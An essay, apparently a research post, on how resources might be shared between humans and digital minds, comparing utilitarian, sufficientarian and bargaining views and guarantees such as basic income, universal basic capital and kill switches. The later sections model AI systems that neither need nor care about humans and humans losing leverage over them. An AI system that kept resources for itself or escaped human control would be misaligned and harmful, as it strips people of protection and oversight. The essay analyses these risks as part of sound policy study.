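A total utilitarian would like B best and rate C about 99.99% as good. A is best for ordinary human interests, but Shulman and Bostrom think C may be more than 90% as good for humans, because digital minds could make the world many orders of magnitude richer than it is today. So while nobody knows who will end up in control, it looks attractive to make C more likely and both A and B less likely. Shulman and Bostrom briefly mention four reasons for doing this: moral error, moral pluralism, game theory and realpolitik.

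The point about moral error is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a decision-maker is 99% confident in total utilitarianism and 1% confident that only human interests count. If the best policy on each view scores 1 and the worst scores 0, B has an expected value of 0.99 and C has 0.99 × 0.9999 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.999. C has the higher expected value unless she is more than about 99.99% confident in utilitarianism.

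This calculation puts both views on the same scale, and a utilitarian could object that far more is at stake if her view is true. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some ways of handling uncertainty about population ethics imply that we should spend everything on super-beneficiaries, even if we think this is unlikely to be best. They find it more plausible that we should set something aside for existing humans.

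Pluralism favours C because both outlooks have supporters, and a choice between A and B would leave one side with almost nothing. Realpolitik, which considers what people with power will accept, also favours C. Hardly any human would agree to B, so a utilitarian who held out for it might get A instead.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) uses game theory to explain why two sides can both do better by compromising than by fighting. Two sides with equal chances of winning everything can each expect half of what they want by fighting. If each side's first gains matter more to it than its later ones, a deal can give both more than half for certain. When a compromise gives digital minds 99.99% of their ideal and humans perhaps 90% of theirs, humans should fight only if they have more than a 90% chance of winning.

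But C depends on astronomical wealth. The society in the worked example would need a billion units, not a million, for C to give each human the 1,000 she needs.

### Whether 0.01% is nearly as good for humans

Mathers objects in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* that Shulman and Bostrom never explain how they get from a very rich economy to the 90% figure. Mathers can only guess that they think extra resources do little for people who already have a high standard of living. But Bostrom suggested in an earlier paper that advanced technology might give people new ways to turn enormous resources into well-being. Mathers doesn't call this a contradiction, because both claims are tentative.

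How good C is for humans depends on how their welfare rises with resources.

| How human welfare rises with resources | Value of C to humans as a percentage of A |
|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.01% |
| Like the square root | 1% |
| Like the logarithm, if A gives people a trillion times what a neutral life takes | 67% |
| Towards a ceiling, with resources 1,000 times as productive as before AI | 9.5% |
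| Towards a ceiling, with resources 10,000 times as productive | 63% |
| Towards a ceiling, with resources 100,000 times as productive | Almost 100% |

The last three rows use a welfare function from *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026), which models how humans and AI systems might divide resources between them. If humans have a share x of all resources, and AI has made resources s times as productive in human hands, human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx). Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63 out of a possible 1.

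With this function, C is 90% as good as A once resources are about 23,000 times as productive as before, which is well within "many orders of magnitude". But the function implies that the best possible future is only about 1.6 times as good for humans as the world before AI. Someone who believes that will find 0.01% of resources nearly as good as all of them, but someone who thinks human lives could become thousands of times better has no reason to agree. With the logarithm, C is 90% as good as A only if A gives people 10⁴⁰ times the resources a neutral life takes.

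Mathers's objection therefore seems right. The 90% figure is mostly an assumption about what humans want.

Desires for food, health and a comfortable home can be fully satisfied, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025), describes selfish desires that can't be. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of herself as possible. Others might want to collect galaxies, or to have a larger galactic art installation than a rival. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their fortunes could earn, which is weak evidence that great wealth doesn't satisfy all of people's selfish wants.

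Some people may care about what happens to everyone else's share. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* describes a scenario in which people try to keep the future small because they expect to be better off in a less crowded universe, as residents sometimes oppose new housing nearby. In reply, a commenter says that the Milky Way has enough stars to give every living human a solar system, and guesses that it contains less than a billionth of the stars we could reach. If so, 0.01% of the reachable stars would be more than 100,000 times the number in the Milky Way.

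The commenter thinks wants on a larger scale than this are more like aesthetic preferences, such as a preference for an untouched universe. Policy C cannot satisfy that preference because it gives nearly all the universe to digital minds. Nor can it satisfy people who want humans to remain in charge or to have more than anyone else. It suits people who want very good lives for themselves and their families, which is probably what most people want most.

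### Compromise between value systems

The two sides in this comparison are moral outlooks, not humans and digital minds. Humans can be total utilitarians, and a digital mind could care mainly about humans. Humans could therefore reach the compromise among themselves before anyone has built a digital mind.

In *Moral Trade*, Ord defines the term as an exchange after which people with different moral views each think that the world is better or that they have better met their obligations. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in which most people have common-sense values and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while the minority filled all the other reachable galaxies with as much welfare as possible. Each group would get almost everything it wanted.

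Such trades work well when one side needs few resources to satisfy its aims, or when the same resources can serve both sides. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could agree to create beings with both. Trades work badly when both sides always want more and the same resources cannot serve both. If Annie and Bob each want as much worship as possible for different gods, their values are quite similar, but every resource one gets is a loss to the other.

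A minority who cared about digital minds could use moral trade to protect them too. If most people were indifferent to digital welfare and improving it took few resources, the minority could probably get large improvements in exchange for small concessions. A compromise could then give digital minds enough even if most people who agreed to it thought digital minds had no claim to anything.

Tomasik gives two examples of when people resist compromise. The first is an agent with increasing returns. If the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, half of all matter produces only a quarter of the possible value, so the agent would prefer an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. This is less of an obstacle to a small human share than to an equal split, because C would still give the agent 99.98% of what it wanted. The second example is a sacred value. People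 often become less willing to give up something sacred when offered money for it, though they may accept something else they hold sacred. Humans who hold human rule sacred might refuse to give it up for any percentage.

Moorhouse and MacAskill worry more about threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can extort resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat animals, and if she carries out the threat, the world is worse in his view than if they had never dealt with each other. Digital minds would make such threats easier, because someone could threaten to create billions that suffer. Shulman and Bostrom think that any consensus policy should include measures against the efficient production of misery, even if those measures somewhat disadvantage humans, because humanity can thrive without producing misery.

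The timing of the bargain also matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that if people bargained now, many of them might get most of what they want from goods they can have enough of. Once they were extremely rich, they would already have those goods and would bargain over their unlimited wants. Tomasik also thinks the universe would be easiest to divide before anyone begins to settle it. But he doubts that digital agents would keep their original goals for billions of years, so an early deal might not last.

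### When humans lose power

Sufficientarians hold that a human's claim to enough doesn't depend on her power, though a powerless person may not get enough. In a bargain, neither side can count on more than it would have had without a deal, so the human share shrinks as humans lose the power to help or hurt the other side. Shulman and Bostrom warned that basing shares on bargaining power comes close to saying that might makes right, and Tomasik accepts that compromises do base shares on power.

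Mohseni models how much power humans would need if AI systems didn't care about them and no longer needed anything from them. Suppose humans could still destroy a fraction γ of what the AI systems produce. The AI systems would rather hand over any share smaller than γ than let the talks fail. Humans need a share of 1/s to be as well off as they were before AI, so an acceptable deal can leave them better off than before only if γ is larger than 1/s.

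If resources have become 10,000 times as productive, humans need only slightly more than 0.01%, and a small amount of leverage could be enough. But a given amount of damage is a smaller fraction of a larger output, so γ falls as AI becomes more capable. Even when a good deal is possible, humans may have to settle for a worse one if the AI systems are more patient or can act faster. A side that is growing stronger also can't credibly promise to keep the present terms later, which gives the weaker side a reason to act while it still can.

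Shulman and Bostrom also think the deal would be harder to keep than to describe. One solution they suggest is creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and who design their successors to want the same. To the objection that this would be like engineering a child's character before birth, they reply that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, whereas a child has a natural default. It may also be possible to give a digital mind a concern for humans without creating inner conflicts.

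This solution relies on goodwill instead of bargaining power. In Mohseni's model, if the AI systems' other goals have no limit, humans need the systems to care about them more as AI becomes more capable, to a degree that approaches perfect alignment. If systems that keep more for themselves spread faster, those that care about humans survive only while someone reliably punishes the others.

Shulman and Bostrom's reasons from game theory and realpolitik weaken as humans lose power, because they depend on what humans can do, but the argument from moral error applies to anyone in charge who has doubts. A digital mind that was 99% confident in total utilitarianism would still have a reason to choose C over B.

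### When needs rise or resources shrink

The argument from moral error depends on how large the human share is. Suppose humans came to need 10% of all resources to live good lives, and that this share was 90% as good for them as having everything. A compromise would then score 0.9 on both views, and someone more than 90% confident in total utilitarianism would prefer B. A sufficientarian who gives absolute priority to people below the threshold would still provide enough, as long as there was enough for everyone. Under a bargain, humans would have to renegotiate, which would help them only if they still had leverage.

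When resources shrink, a fixed percentage can protect humans better than a guarantee of enough. In the shortage with 1,000,000 digital minds, minimising the total shortfall left humans with nothing. A deal that gave humans 10% of the million units would still provide 1,000 units each, however many copies the digital minds made. The percentage is better for humans when the digital population grows, but sufficientarianism protects them better if their own needs increase.

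### Forms of the guarantee

A guarantee has to specify how much humans receive and how securely they hold it. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, mainly address security. They discuss artificial general intelligence that includes full robotics and could leave many people unable to earn a living. They set aside how much of the economy's output a state would redistribute, and rank the main proposals by how much control people would have over capital, meaning the machines, buildings and firms that produce income.

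| Proposal | How people would control the capital |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Not at all; robot owners make annual gifts because their cooperation with one another depends on it |
| Universal basic income | They vote for lawmakers, who tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state owns shares in firms and distributes the dividends |
| Universal basic capital | Each person owns shares, votes as a shareholder and receives dividends directly |
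| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Each person can also shut down or destroy some of the equipment |

Trammell and Ho know of no one who proposes relying on philanthropy, and they include kill switches mainly to show how far control could go. They also mention universal basic services, in which the state provides necessities such as housing and food for free.

Some people worry that states might stop paying a basic income. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because workers could strike, and people whose labour is worthless would not have that leverage. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support large numbers of elderly and disabled people whose labour they do not value highly. But they can see why people want a firmer guarantee. Shareholders can receive dividends wherever a company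 moves, while a basic income depends on the state being able to tax the company.

How much people receive is a separate choice. Suppose humans begin with 100,000 of the million units, exactly enough, and then circumstances change.

| What the society promises | Output rises fivefold | A human's needs double | Output falls by 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed level of welfare | 1,000 units each | 2,000 | 1,000 |
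| A fixed income | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A tenth of the original capital | 1,000 to 5,000 | 1,000 | About 400 |
| A tenth of all output | 5,000 | 1,000 | 400 |

Income from capital depends on why output rises. If the existing machines become more productive, owning a tenth of them brings in five times as much. If digital minds save and build new machines while humans spend all their dividends, the humans' income may not rise at all.

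A sufficientarian would choose the fixed level of welfare, because it is the only promise in the table that gives humans enough in all three cases. Keeping that promise requires paying different amounts to different beings. Mathers points out that states already pay disabled people benefits that others cannot claim, and that few people call this unfair discrimination. Universal services would also suit a sufficientarian. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that artificial general intelligence could let societies use such services to allocate resources by people's genuine needs instead of by price.

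She would care about who controls capital only if it affected whether people stayed above the threshold. Keeping them above it might be a good reason to give humans capital, but she would want to stop them from selling it, since someone who sold their shares and spent the money could end up with too little.

A promise of welfare or income also needs a source of revenue. In the simulations of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a state that promises a universal income but taxes too little runs into explosive debt. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect almost all income eventually to go to capital such as computing hardware and robots. They therefore favour universal basic capital, or a basic income that rises with capital income and is paid for by taxing capital. They also point out that gains going to autonomous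 AI affect inequality among a country's people in the same way as gains going to foreigners. A state could not tax either kind of gain if the owners were beyond its reach.

An egalitarian's choice depends on what she wants to equalise. Equal capital would leave the humans starving, and so would equal incomes. If she wants equal welfare, she can't accept a fixed percentage, because the right percentage changes with the population. Humans should get half of all resources if there are 100,000 digital minds, but about 11% if there are 800,000. If she cares only about inequality among humans, she has a good reason to spread ownership. In the same simulations, wealth taxes reduce the Gini coefficient of wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1, while an income tax combined with a basic income barely changes it.

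A bargainer on the human side would probably choose a percentage or a stake in capital. Both sides would then gain from growth without having to agree on how much a human needs. The bargainer would also have the best reason of the three to want kill switches, because they increase γ. In Mohseni's model, humans who want 10% of output from AI systems that neither need them nor care about them must be able to destroy more than 10% of that output.

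However, some of the equipment might be running digital minds. A human who can destroy a data centre full of conscious beings is holding them hostage, and a sufficientarian who thinks those beings have a claim to enough could not accept that as a way of protecting her own claim. Switches on mines or factories would be less objectionable, but accidents and sabotage would still be serious risks.

A society could also promise humans either enough to live on or a tenth of output, whichever is larger. In the three cases in the table, each human would get 5,000, 2,000 and 1,000 units respectively. Digital minds would insure humans against bad times and share the gains of good times with them. If output fell to 150,000 units, the humans would still receive 100,000, and the digital minds would have only half of what they need. A bargainer might accept that to get a deal, but a sufficientarian who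 thinks digital minds have an equal claim to enough could not.
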